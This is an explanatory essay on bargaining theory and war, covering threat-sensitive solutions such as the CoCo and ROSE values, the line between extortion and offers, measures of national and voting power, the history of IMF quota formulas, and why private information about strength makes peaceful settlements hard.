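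Suppose two hot-dog sellers, Alice and Bob, can each go to a beach or an airport. Alone at the beach, Alice would earn $200 and Bob $100. Alone at the airport, each would earn half as much. If they go to the same place, each earns half what they would earn there alone. The best total is $250, with Alice at the beach and Bob at the airport. In the contest, both do best by going to the beach, where Alice earns $100 and Bob earns $50. Alice's CoCo value is half the best total plus half her $50 lead, or $125 + $25 = $150, and Bob's is the remaining $100. To reach this split, Alice takes the beach and pays Bob $50 to go to the airport.

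In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor (2022) considers this result acceptable but objects to what the CoCo value does in richer settings. In the contest, making the other party lose a dollar is as good as earning one. Someone who finds a free way to do $1,000 of damage can therefore demand $500 for not doing it. If the payoffs in Treutlein's example are amounts of money, player 2 can finish 5 ahead in the contest by threatening harm. The highest combined payoff is 8, so player 2 gets 6.5 and player 1 gets 1.5, which preserves the difference of 5.

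Economists have a related value for games with any number of players, which also counts the players' ability to threaten each other. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, say it has had few applications in economics, partly because its existing definition for more than two players is ad hoc.

### Fallbacks that ignore threats

Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options never leaves a party worse off. Nash's axioms for the threat game include a version of it. The game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, shows why one might reject this assumption. If a driver's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of the driver's, a sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a steering wheel can leave the driver worse off, because the opponent can now demand that the driver swerve some of the time.

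Diffractor's first alternative uses an equilibrium as the fallback, where each party does what is best for itself given what the other does. The parties then choose the plan with the highest total and split the gain equally. In Treutlein's example, the fallback is (3, 3) and the highest total is 8, so each player gets 4, regardless of player 2's ability to harm player 1.

Diffractor would also allow correlated equilibria, in which the parties coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. These are easier to compute than ordinary equilibria. But many games have more than one equilibrium of either kind, and the choice between them can matter a great deal. In the hot-dog example, Alice ends up with $150 if both sellers would go to the beach after a breakdown, $200 if Bob would leave the beach to her, and $125 if she would leave it to him. All three are equilibria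 because neither seller could earn more by moving alone.

This rule is also harder to apply to more than two parties. The amount a group could secure by leaving depends on whether the parties outside it fight each other, work together or act separately. Diffractor offers several ways to define that amount without settling on one.

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", which gives a single answer when parties can pay each other. With two parties, the calculation starts by supposing that one commits to an action and the other will respond in its own interest. The first party can offer the second just enough money to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead, and keeps the rest as its surplus.

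In Treutlein's example, suppose player 1 commits to looking after itself. Player 2 could get 3 by doing the same, but if it helped player 1 instead, the total would be 7. Player 1 can therefore give player 2 enough to leave it with 3, and keep 4. Committing to help would leave player 1 with 3, so its best surplus is 4, and so is player 2's. Each player's ROSE value is half of the highest total plus half of the difference between its own surplus and the other's, so both get 4. If player 2 committed to harming player 1, its surplus would fall to 2, because the harm lowers the total as well as the amount player 1 would accept.

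The ROSE value is less effective against harm that depends on what the victim does. Suppose player 2 can set a tripwire. If player 1 helps, the payoffs are 2 for player 1 and 5 for player 2, but if player 1 looks after itself, they are −3 and 2. Player 1 would now help for its own sake and get only 2, so player 2's surplus rises to 5. Player 2's ROSE value becomes 4.5 and player 1's becomes 3.5. Making the tripwire more destructive would not increase player 2's share further, because player 1 would already avoid setting it off. A player can still gain from threats under this rule, but the gain depends on what the threats let that player obtain, not on how much damage they would do.

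### Wars fought for gain

The main argument for ignoring threats is that rewarding them encourages people to make them. If the ability to do $1,000 of damage gains a party $500 in a bargain, the party has a reason to acquire that ability even if it never expects to use it, and the money spent on weapons is then a loss to everyone. If others know that a party never gives in to threats, they have less reason to threaten it.

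That argument works when the threatener would rather not carry out the threat, but not when it expects to gain from fighting. State A in the earlier example expects 0.7 from war, so it would attack rather than accept half of the prize, whether or not it ever hoped B would give in. Leaving war out of the calculation would not make A any less willing to fight.

Diffractor's alternatives would still count this war, since fighting is the best A can do for itself without an agreement. They can therefore reward a party for a very harmful action if the party would take it for its own benefit. They exclude only harm that a party would threaten purely to get a better deal.

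This distinction can hurt weak parties as well as protect them. Suppose B could destroy half of the prize during a war, which would reduce A's war payoff from 0.7 to 0.3 and B's from 0.1 to 0. The symmetric Nash solution gives A 0.65 and B 0.35 if the rule counts this threat, but 0.8 and 0.2 if the rule ignores it. A weak state that relies on the threat of retaliation to deter invasion would therefore lose much of its bargaining position under a rule that ignores such threats.

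A commenter on Diffractor's post suggested that the fallback should reflect what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. This is the right standard if the aim is to prevent defection. The commenter also noted that it is hard to apply, because nobody observes a conflict that an agreement has prevented. Cases in which bargaining failed could provide evidence, but they may differ from those in which it succeeded.

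What would really happen can also depend on who is watching. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* (Armstrong 2020) considers an extorter with twenty targets. If one refuses to pay, carrying out the threat may persuade the other nineteen to give in. Suppose Alice's button worked on twenty people and she demanded $1,000 from each. Pressing it against the one who refused would cost her $500 but could protect $19,000 in payments. It would then be in her interest to press it, even though doing so would be irrational if she and her target were the only two people involved.

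A single target facing many possible extorters, such as a government dealing with hostage-takers, has a reason to refuse because giving in would encourage others. When there are only two parties of comparable power, such as the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, neither has other similar states to impress. Armstrong thinks the outcome then depends heavily on individual decisions and personalities.

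Even when a threat is real, a rule can take it into account without giving the threatener an equal share of the gains from avoiding war. Ray and Vohra (2024) propose a version of the Nash solution for groups that can leave an agreement. What a group could get by leaving limits the agreement, but the rule does not subtract it from the group's payoff before dividing the gains. A's war payoff could likewise serve only as a minimum for A's share. If A and B would both get nothing after a peaceful breakdown, the Nash solution starts at 0.5 each, and the threat of war raises A's share only to its war payoff of 0.7. B keeps 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would get if war were the disagreement point. The drawback, shared with the version of Mutual Worth that allows only improvements, is that a slight underestimate of one side's war payoff would lead to war.

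### Is it a threat or an offer?

A rule that excludes threats needs a way to distinguish them from ordinary offers, because both can take the form "give me this, or I will do that". For example, a seller who refuses to lower a price is threatening to walk away, but few people would call that extortion.

*Extortion and trade negotiations* (Armstrong 2016) argues that the difference between extortion and trade depends on the default, meaning what would have happened without the threat or offer. An extorter gives up the default to make a threat. If the victim resists and the extorter carries out the threat, the victim ends up worse off than under the default. A buyer who rejects a seller's price just goes without the goods. Whether something is extortion is separate from whether it is fair, since a person can use extortion to get fair treatment. Armstrong notes that many of the civil rights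 movement's boycotts would count as extortion under some choices of default.

People often disagree about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, so they saw the Soviet deployment as a threat. But the United States had already placed nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet Union, so a Soviet leader could regard missiles near a rival's border as normal.

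The same problem arises with A and B. Suppose each holds half of the territory, and A demands 0.8 of it and threatens a war that would leave B with 0.1. If the existing division is the default, the demand is extortion, because B would be worse off after resisting than it is now. If the default is the war that A would otherwise fight, A is offering B 0.2 instead of 0.1.

One way to choose the default is to ask what each party would do if it believed that no threat or offer could influence the other. Alice would not press her button, because doing so would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. By this test, her demand for money is extortion. But A would still attack, so its demand counts as an offer. Existing borders may be a fairer default, and John Rawls rejected threat advantage as a basis for justice, but neither point would make peace more profitable for A.

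### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

A party that always accepts an unfair bargain when the alternative is worse gives others a reason to offer it nothing better. But if it always refuses, it will lose good deals with people who honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests a compromise in which a party accepts less than its fair share only if the other party also ends up with less than the first party considers fair.

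In Yudkowsky's example, two players get 12 each if they cooperate throughout a game and 8 each if they never do. The first player thinks (12, 12) is fair, and the second thinks (11, 13) is fair. They might settle on (10, 11). Both get more than 8, but the second player gets less than the 12 it would have had under equal terms, so it gains nothing from having an idea of fairness that favours itself.

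Armstrong suggested in the comments that each player should get what the other thinks it deserves, which would give (11, 12), better for both players than (10, 11). But a player would then lose nothing by understating what the other deserves, and a commenter objected that players could use this to punish each other.

The same policy can work through chance. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a division of $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Ultimatum game*, a LessWrong page on this problem, considers a responder who thinks $5 is fair and accepts a smaller offer *q* with probability

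(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83 percent of the time, so the proposer expects $4.98 and the responder $3.32. The responder accepts an offer of $1 about 55 percent of the time, so the proposer expects $4.97. The proposer never gains by offering less than $5, but one who honestly thinks $4 is fair still has a good chance of a deal.

Chance is less useful against extortion. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and has bound herself to press the button if he refuses. She would have $11,000 if he paid and $9,500 if he didn't. If Bob pays less than a third of the time, she expects less than the $10,000 she already has, so the threat isn't worth making. But if she can change her mind after a refusal, she loses nothing by making the demand, and any chance that Bob will pay gives her a reason to try. Bob should therefore always refuse.

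B also cannot use this policy to hold A to an equal split, because A would fight if B refused. A demand for 0.8 gives A at least 0.7 on average, however often B refuses. B can only choose some share above 0.7 and make it unprofitable for A to ask for more. Suppose B considers 0.8 fair and A demands 0.85. If B accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time, A expects slightly less than 0.8 and would have done better to ask for 0.8. But B must then be prepared to fight more than a third of the time, and those wars will happen if A honestly believes it deserves 0.85.

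## How well can power be measured?

An arbitrator who bases a bargain on each party's odds of victory has to estimate those odds, and the estimate will usually be inaccurate. How large the error can be before a party prefers to fight depends on how much a war would destroy.

### The margin for error

Suppose again that A has a 0.8 chance of winning a prize worth 1 and that war would cost each side 0.1, so A expects 0.7 from war and B expects 0.1. Both sides know these figures, but the arbitrator knows only the costs and estimates A's chance of winning at *e*. The arbitrator therefore calculates war payoffs of *e* − 0.1 for A and 0.9 − *e* for B, and the symmetric Nash solution gives A exactly *e*. A accepts this if *e* is at least 0.7, and B accepts it if *e* is at most 0.9. Both sides therefore accept the settlement if the arbitrator's estimate is off by no more than 0.1 in either direction,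 but a larger error gives one of them a reason to fight.

With a true chance *p* and costs *c* and *d*, the arbitrator would give A a share of e + (d − c)/2, which stays inside the bargaining range as long as

|e − p| ≤ (c + d)/2

The margin for error is half the total cost of the war, however unevenly that cost falls on the two sides. Arbitrators can misjudge the costs too. Overestimating both by the same amount does no harm, because A's share depends only on the difference between them. But if war would cost each side 0.1 and the arbitrator thinks it would cost B 0.2, A's share rises by 0.05. That error alone uses up half the margin, leaving only the other half for mistakes about the odds that also favor A.

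Suppose two equally strong states face an arbitrator whose estimates are normally distributed around the truth. The table shows how often the arbitrator's proposal would lead one of them to fight.

| Cost of war to each side | Standard error of 0.05 | Standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 69% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 32% |
| 0.2 | Under 0.01% | 5% |

An arbitrator therefore needs a precise estimate of power when war would do the parties little harm. When war would be ruinous, a crude estimate is enough, and the parties may not need one at all. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.3 in the first example, the arbitrator could misjudge power by 0.3 and still keep the peace. An equal split, which requires no estimate, would also keep the peace.

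### Counting resources

The usual measure of a state's power in international relations is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2014) gives its formula, a simple average of a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. To compare two states, researchers divide one state's index by the sum of both and call the result the capability ratio.

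The only reason for giving the six components equal weight is simplicity. Two of them measure population and a third measures the number of soldiers, so a populous country scores well even if it is poor. The index also put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in the 1980s, when the Soviet economy was close to collapse.

The political scientist Michael Beckley traced this kind of error to confusing gross with net resources. A country has to feed, police and protect its own people before it can use anything against a rival, so a large poor country may have little left over. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley proposed multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per head, a rough guide to how much of its output is free for other uses. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter on these measures, describes a more direct correction by Anders, Fariss and Markowitz, who subtract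 from GDP the cost of keeping the population alive at subsistence level. They call the remainder surplus domestic product.

These corrections can change which country looks stronger. For example, a populous country with a billion people and a rich one with 200 million might each have a GDP of $10 trillion. The populous country has more soldiers and makes more steel, while the rich one spends more on its forces. The populous country's CINC score is 12 percent of the world total, and the rich one's is 8 percent. Subsistence costs $1,000 per person.

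| Measure | Populous country | Rich country | Rich country's share of the pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GDP | $10 trillion | $10 trillion | 50% |
| Surplus domestic product | $9 trillion | $9.8 trillion | 52% |
| GDP times GDP per head (populous country = 1) | 1 | 5 | 83% |

If an arbitrator read the last column as the rich country's chance of winning a war, the estimates in the first and last rows would differ by 0.43. With war costs of 0.1 on each side, at most one of those estimates could be close enough to the truth to deter war.

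None of these figures is a probability, though. A country with 40 percent of a pair's resources might win nine wars in ten if it is defending mountains, or hardly any if it has to cross an ocean. North Vietnam outlasted the United States with a small fraction of the resources America had. Beckley's product also places Luxembourg far above Ethiopia, although Luxembourg's army has only about a thousand soldiers. Such oddities matter less for comparing great powers, which was Beckley's main concern.

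### Learning from past disputes

Researchers can also use past conflicts to estimate how much each resource matters. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio predicted the outcomes of militarised disputes between states barely better than random guessing. They then trained an ensemble of machine-learning models, which combines the forecasts of several methods, on the same disputes, using the separate components of CINC as inputs. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude.

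The raw data were the same, so much of the trouble with CINC must come from the averaging. A fixed average gives an extra percentage point of world steel production the same weight as an extra point of world military spending, for every pair of countries. A trained model can learn that steel matters little, or that it matters only when two armies are of similar size. Carroll and Kenkel also replaced the usual measure with their score in 18 earlier studies that controlled for power, and this usually improved the fit, including on data held back from the estimation. In another replication, using their score reversed a published finding about when a mismatch between power and benefits is most dangerous. Morelli and colleagues applied the same approach to civil conflicts to build their ethnic-group measure.

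The starting point was very low, so even an order-of-magnitude improvement could leave most of the error. As a hypothetical example, if the capability ratio removed 1 percent of the error in a guess, a measure ten times as good would remove only 10 percent.

A forecast can also be right on average but useless to an arbitrator. Suppose a model gives one side a 0.6 chance of winning in each of a large group of disputes, and that side wins 60 percent of them. The model is well calibrated by the usual standards. But suppose the side's true chance is 0.8 in half of the disputes and 0.4 in the other half, and the parties know which kind they are in. If war costs each side 0.1, a settlement that gives the favoured side 0.6 fails every time. In the first kind of dispute, the favoured side expects 0.7 from war, and in the second, its opponent expects 0.5 from war but only gets 0.4 from the settlement.

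Power is also hard to measure because most militarised disputes end without a clear winner. Suppose a model gives A a 0.3 chance of victory, a 0.6 chance of stalemate and a 0.1 chance of defeat. If a stalemate would divide the prize evenly, A's expected share is 0.6 before costs. If it would leave the present borders in place and A holds a fifth of the territory, A's expected share is 0.42. The model's forecast is the same in both cases, so calculating A's share requires a separate assumption about how a stalemate would divide the prize.

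The training data also include only disputes that happened. Where one side would obviously have won, the other may have given way before any dispute began, so the data contain few of these cases, which are also the ones where an equal split does worst.

### Power in a vote

Power is easier to define when parties vote, because the rules determine which coalitions win. Suppose three parties hold 49, 48 and 3 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and a bill needs 51 votes. Any two parties can pass it, but none can alone. The third party is therefore as useful a coalition partner as the second, though it has only a sixteenth as many seats.

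Two indices make this precise. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik (1954) imagined the parties joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and counted how often each party's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Three parties can join in six orders. Here the second to arrive always completes a winning coalition, and each party comes second in two of the orders, so each has a third of the power. John Banzhaf (1965) ignored the order and counted the winning coalitions that would lose if a given party left. Each party is critical to two such coalitions, so each again has a third of the power.

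Different power indices can give different results. Suppose three parties hold 50, 49 and 1 seats. The largest party can win with either of the others, but the other two cannot win without it. The parties can join a coalition in six orders, and the largest party's arrival is decisive in four of them, so the Shapley-Shubik index gives it two thirds of the power. It is critical in three winning coalitions and each of the others is critical in one, so the Banzhaf index gives it three fifths. The choice between the indices depends on whether the order in which a coalition forms should matter, which cannot be determined from the seat counts.

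The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, and the Shapley-Shubik index treats every order of arrival as equally likely. Neither accounts for which parties are willing to work together, so both could give a third of the power to a small party that has no real influence because neither large party can accept its programme. Even where the indices are accurate, an equal split may not last. If the three parties in the first parliament are dividing a budget, any two of them can vote to share what the third was going to get, so no division is in the core. Voting power also counts only while everybody obeys the vote. If the parliament broke up and its parties fought, the party with 3 seats could not keep a third share through its votes alone.

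### What refusal costs

Measures of resources and votes describe a party's means. John Harsanyi thought a measure of power should instead describe what influence costs each side. In *Measurement of Social Power, Opportunity Costs, and the Theory of Two-Person Bargaining Games* (1962), he defined the strength of A's power over B, with respect to a particular action, as what B would lose by refusing to take it. The cost of that power is what A must expect to give up to get B to comply.

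In the earlier example, Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 by pressing a button that costs her $500. If she credibly threatens to press it unless Bob does her some service, refusing costs him $10,000. She would have the same strength of power over him if she offered him $10,000 for the service. But she pays for the offer only if Bob agrees and for the threat only if he refuses, so a threat that always works costs her nothing.

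On this definition, a party's power depends on whom it is trying to influence and what it demands, so nobody has a general amount of power. Suppose A offers B a fifth of the prize and will go to war if B refuses. B expects 0.1 from war, so B loses 0.1 by refusing. If A offers only 0.12, B loses 0.02 by refusing, and if A offers less than 0.1, B does better to refuse. A's armies are the same throughout, but A's power to make B agree falls to zero as the demand grows. Harsanyi therefore preferred to describe power by a schedule that relates what A spends to the pressure it produces, much as a supply curve relates price to quantity.

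Of these measures, Harsanyi's is the closest to the condition a bargain must meet, because a party defects when it would gain by refusing. But the measure cannot replace an estimate of the odds, because calculating what B would lose by refusing requires knowing what B can expect from war.

### Being able to reach many goals

Another family of measures, mostly from research on artificial agents, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. An early version, POWER, averages the best result an agent could obtain for each of a range of possible goals. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends the definition to situations where results also depend on other agents. It holds the others' strategies fixed and measures how well an agent could do on average if it responded to them as well as possible.

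In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, the second wins if they differ, and winning is worth 1. If both always show heads, the first player can get 1 by continuing to do so and the second could get 1 by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1. If each tosses a fair coin instead, neither can expect more than a half whatever it does, so each has a POWER of a half. Stavrianos proved more generally that in any game whose payoffs always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only if every player is already responding optimally to the others. As play improves, players have fewer mistakes to exploit, and their combined POWER falls towards that minimum.

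One commenter found the theorem rather obvious and pointed out that the definition creates a new problem, since using it requires working out which strategies the others are following. This is a serious problem for bargaining. Either of two badly led armies might be able to win the whole prize if it alone improved its plans. Both would then have a POWER of 1, and no split of the prize could give each side a fallback of 1. Alex Turner, who supervised the work, added that the definition leaves out the power of committing first, as when a driver in the game of chicken throws away the steering wheel.

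Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed a measure for a different purpose. They want AI systems to increase people's power without having to guess what people want. Their measure counts the goals a person could reach, where each goal is an event such as ending up in a certain situation. If the person could bring about goal *g* with probability V(g), given what they know, how well they reason and what others are likely to do, their power in bits is

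W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals. Someone who can choose among four certain outcomes has 2 bits of power. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much the measure discounts goals the person can reach only some of the time. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to exceed 1, so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. They recommend 2 because it makes the scale symmetric around zero.

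The choice of exponent can determine who counts as more powerful. Suppose one person can reach any of four goals for certain, and another can reach any of nine goals with probability 0.6. With an exponent of 1.5, the second person has slightly more power (2.06 bits against 2), but with an exponent of 2 they have less (1.70 bits against 2). Both exponents meet the requirement, and no fact about the two people favours either exponent. Heitzig and Potham chose theirs for the incentives it would give a machine, which is sensible in their setting but doesn't help an arbitrator choose an exponent.

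These measures can rank the same two people differently. Suppose Alice and Bob still have $10,000 each, so they are equal in wealth. Bob has a workshop in which he can make any of 16 things, while Alice can make only two things or press her button. Measured by reachable goals, Bob has 4 bits of power and Alice has about 1.6. In Harsanyi's sense, Alice has great power over Bob, provided he believes her threat, and he has none over her. If she would not actually press the button, it adds nothing to what she could secure without an agreement.

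An arbitrator trying to prevent a fight needs the measure of power that predicts how each party expects to fare in it. Other measures may suit other purposes, such as deciding whose freedom most needs protection. But parties who expect the result to apply to them have a reason to argue for the measure that favors them.

### The quotas of the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial difficulty, has weighted its members by formula since it was founded. Each member's quota sets how much it must pay in and most of its votes, and guides how much it can borrow. The first formula was designed to produce quotas chosen in advance, though quotas look like a measurement because the Fund derives them partly from economic statistics.

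In April 1943 Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury official behind the American plan for the International Monetary Fund, asked the economist Raymond Mikesell to devise a formula for quotas based on countries' gold and dollar holdings, national incomes and foreign trade. White did not specify the weights, but he required the quotas to total about $10 billion and the four main wartime allies to have the largest, in an order the president and the secretary of state had already agreed on. He said he did not care where France ranked.

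Mikesell had four days and a desk calculator. Only the United States and Britain had official figures for national income, so he pieced together the rest from wage rates, family budgets and tax data, and later admitted that he had taken some liberties to reach the required quotas. After dozens of trials he arrived at this formula:

quota = (2% of national income + 5% of gold and dollar holdings + 10% of average imports + 10% of the maximum variation in exports) × (1 + average exports / national income)

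A country with an income of $10 billion, reserves of $1 billion, average imports and exports of $1 billion each, and a maximum variation in exports of $500 million would get $400 million from the first bracket and $440 million in all. Mikesell added the second bracket because it brought the results closer to White's targets.

| Country | What White wanted | What the formula gave |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
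| United Kingdom and colonies | About half the US quota | $1.3 billion |
| Soviet Union | Just under the British quota | $763 million |
| China | Somewhat less than the Soviet quota | $350 million |
| France | No preference | $700–800 million |

To put France below China, Mikesell would have had to give it an income less than half of Britain's, when the evidence pointed to at least two thirds. The Treasury's first memorandum listed eleven countries, but not France. By January 1944, a longer Treasury list had simply raised China to $600 million and set France at $500 million. The draft plan sent to other governments in July 1943 had named the relevant factors but not their weights.

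The choice of weights mattered a great deal. An earlier draft of White's, which used a similar list of factors plus population, had given the United States 61 percent of the total, while Mikesell's formula gave it 29 percent. But even though Mikesell could choose the weights and manipulate the data, he failed to make China outrank France, and someone had to make that last change by hand. Published statistics do limit how far a formula can be manipulated, and better ones would have limited Mikesell more.

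The present formula dates from 2008 and uses much the same variables. GDP has a weight of 50 percent, openness to trade and finance 30 percent, the variability of a country's receipts and capital flows 15 percent, and reserves 5 percent. A further step compresses the differences between members. The GDP measure is a blend of 60 percent GDP at market exchange rates and 40 percent GDP adjusted for local prices, which favours poorer countries. Actual quotas can also differ from the formula's results. China produces about a sixth of the world's output at market rates but has about 6 percent of the votes.

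In December 2023 the members approved a 50 percent increase in quotas but left voting shares unchanged (Central Banking, *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*). The IMF (2024) then aimed to develop possible ways to realign the shares, including a new formula, by June 2025. By April 2025 the members had postponed this work by a year and reduced it to a set of principles, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2025), which monitors the Fund. The principles appeared in April 2026, and the G-24 (2026), a group of developing countries, welcomed them and asked for timely progress on the next review. The 2023 increase had still not taken effect, and the United States had not ratified it by that spring (Bretton Woods Project, 2026). *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) reported that the Fund had moved the deadline for consent to 15 November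 2026.

The principles, published by the IMF (2026), reaffirm four tests for a quota formula. It should be simple and transparent, fit the several roles that quotas play, rest on good and timely data, and "produce results that are broadly acceptable to the membership". According to the document, members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still passes. Under the last test, members judge a formula partly by whether they accept the ranking it produces, which is not evidence that it measures accurately. White did much the same in 1943, but members now do so openly and no single official chooses the ranking.

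The formula is still useful, because members who agree on one no longer have to negotiate every quota separately, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But it records a bargain about weights, so it cannot also be the neutral estimate of power on which that bargain was supposed to rest. It is also hard to change. A new formula needs 85 percent of the votes, as the Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025) explains, and GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* puts the American share at roughly 16 percent. The United States can therefore block any new formula, including one that would end its veto by taking its share below 15 percent.

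## Why is an impartial estimate of power hard to get?

The International Monetary Fund can at least work from published statistics. In a dispute that could lead to war, often only one side knows the facts that matter most, such as its plans, its troops' morale and what its allies will do. If a rule gives more to stronger parties, that side also gains by distorting the estimate of its power.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

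According to Fearon, states have reasons both to exaggerate their strength and to hide it. A state that seems strong can win concessions and deter challenges, but a state that reveals how it would win a war may lose its advantage.

Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war that costs each side 0.1, but only because of a secret plan of attack. If B learned of the plan, A's chance would fall to 0.6. A has a good case for a larger share, but can't prove it without losing the advantage it rests on. If A reveals the plan, the symmetric Nash solution gives it 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 it expects from keeping the secret and attacking.

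Fearon's main example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" meant 0.95, the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to 1.45. A division could then have satisfied both sides only if they expected their combined losses from fighting to equal at least 0.45 of the value of what was at stake.

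Japan had better information than Russia. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how much recent reforms had improved their own army. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its own army, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

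Everyone has a reason to exaggerate, so even true warnings carry little weight. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its claims more credible by doing something that a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its troops, but these steps can also make war more likely. A rising state may even seek a war to show how strong it has become.

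Inspectors could verify some kinds of strength, such as whether a country has nuclear weapons, but countries may refuse inspection. Baliga and Sjöström explain that an unarmed country invites attack if it admits it has no weapons, while a well-armed one may frighten its neighbours, so ambiguity can be safer than disclosure. A rebel group that reveals who pays for its weapons helps the government cut off the money. An arbitrator therefore can't assume a party is weak because it refuses inspection.

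### When nobody can check a claim

Suppose A is either strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. A knows which, but B and the arbitrator know only that A has a one in four chance of being strong. War again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

| | A's war payoff | B's war payoff | A's share under the symmetric Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is strong | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
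| A is weak | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the arbitrator asks A how strong it is and applies the Nash solution to the answer, a weak A can double its share by lying. The arbitrator could remove the incentive to lie by giving A the same share whatever it says. But a strong A will fight if it is offered less than 0.7, so B can get at most 0.3. B expects 0.4 from war on average, since A is probably weak, so B would rather fight.

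The arbitrator can keep A honest only by making it risky to claim strength. Suppose such a claim leads to war with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives A a share of 0.7, while admitting weakness gives A 0.54 for certain. A weak A that lied would expect

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

so it gains nothing by lying. A strong A expects 0.7 and B expects 0.4, the same as each expects from war, so both are willing to take part. But war breaks out 40 percent of the time when A is strong, or 10 percent of the time overall. A theorem in Baliga and Sjöström's survey implies that no procedure can do better in this case.

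The threat of war discourages lying because a weak A has more to lose by fighting. To get an honest answer, B still has to give a weak A 0.54, when A's true strength would earn it only 0.4 under the Nash solution.

If A were at least as likely to be strong as weak, B would expect no more than 0.3 from war. The arbitrator could then give A 0.7 without asking any questions, and both sides would accept.

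### What no procedure can do

Similar results hold when both sides have private information. The proofs use the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure. Under this principle, any outcome a procedure leads to could also be reached by asking each party how strong it is, under rules that give it no reason to lie. If no procedure of this simpler kind can keep the peace, then no summit, arbitration or exchange of offers can either.

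In *Conflict and the Social Contract*, Bester and Wärneryd (2006) considered two parties in dispute over a prize. Both are indifferent to risk, and each knows only its own strength, which is statistically independent of the other's. A party's chance of winning a war rises with its own strength and falls with its opponent's. Bester and Wärneryd proved that a contract can guarantee peace only if war would destroy enough of the prize.

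Suppose A's chance of winning is

0.5 + 0.3*s* − 0.3*t*

where *s* is A's strength and *t* is B's, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If A is as strong as possible, it expects to beat an average opponent with probability 0.65. The same is true of B. If war would leave a fraction θ of the prize, each side might therefore demand 0.65θ. Both demands fit within the prize only if θ is at most 0.77, so war must destroy at least 23 percent of it. If war would destroy more than half, an equal split is acceptable to both sides however strong they are.

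Bester and Wärneryd also found that peace is easier to guarantee when the parties are more likely to be strong. A strong party is most tempted to fight when it expects a weak opponent.

Baliga and Sjöström calculate how often war must happen. If the costs of war are *c* and *d*, and α and β are the amounts by which the two sides' private strength can change the odds, the probability of war is at least

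½ − (c + d)/(α + β)

whenever this is positive. In the example, α and β are both 0.3. With costs of 0.1 on each side, at least one dispute in six ends in war. The formula depends on how uncertain the odds are, not on which side they favour. Two states that know they are almost equal can settle on something close to an equal split. Two states that agree which of them is stronger, but not by how much, may be unable to settle.

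Parties in these models can sign binding agreements. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, instead let either side reject a settlement after seeing it, using whatever it has learned during the talks. They found that no procedure can then guarantee peace if the total cost of war is below a threshold, which is 0.3 in the example. If war costs the two sides 0.2 in total, an outsider could make up the difference with a subsidy worth a tenth of the prize. Each side could then have 0.55, the most that either could expect from fighting.

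Fey and Ramsay also proved that if a procedure always prevents war, a party's expected settlement cannot depend on its private strength. This is a serious problem for weighting by power, because a rule that guarantees peace can still take account of strength that everyone can see, but cannot reward strength that only the party knows about.

A procedure that cannot guarantee peace may still be much better than what the parties would do on their own. Suppose, in the case where A is either strong or weak, that B can make a single final offer. If B offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3. If B offers 0.3, a weak A accepts and a strong A fights, so B expects 0.55. B therefore makes the low offer, and the risk of war is 25 percent, compared with 10 percent under the procedure.

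### Why private costs are less of a problem

Now suppose everyone knows that A has a 0.8 chance of winning, but only A knows whether war would cost it 0.1 or 0.3. If war costs B 0.1, the symmetric Nash solution would give A 0.8 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so A has a reason to understate its costs. Fey and Ramsay show that the arbitrator can avoid this problem by giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning, here 0.8 and 0.2, because that rule doesn't require an estimate of costs.

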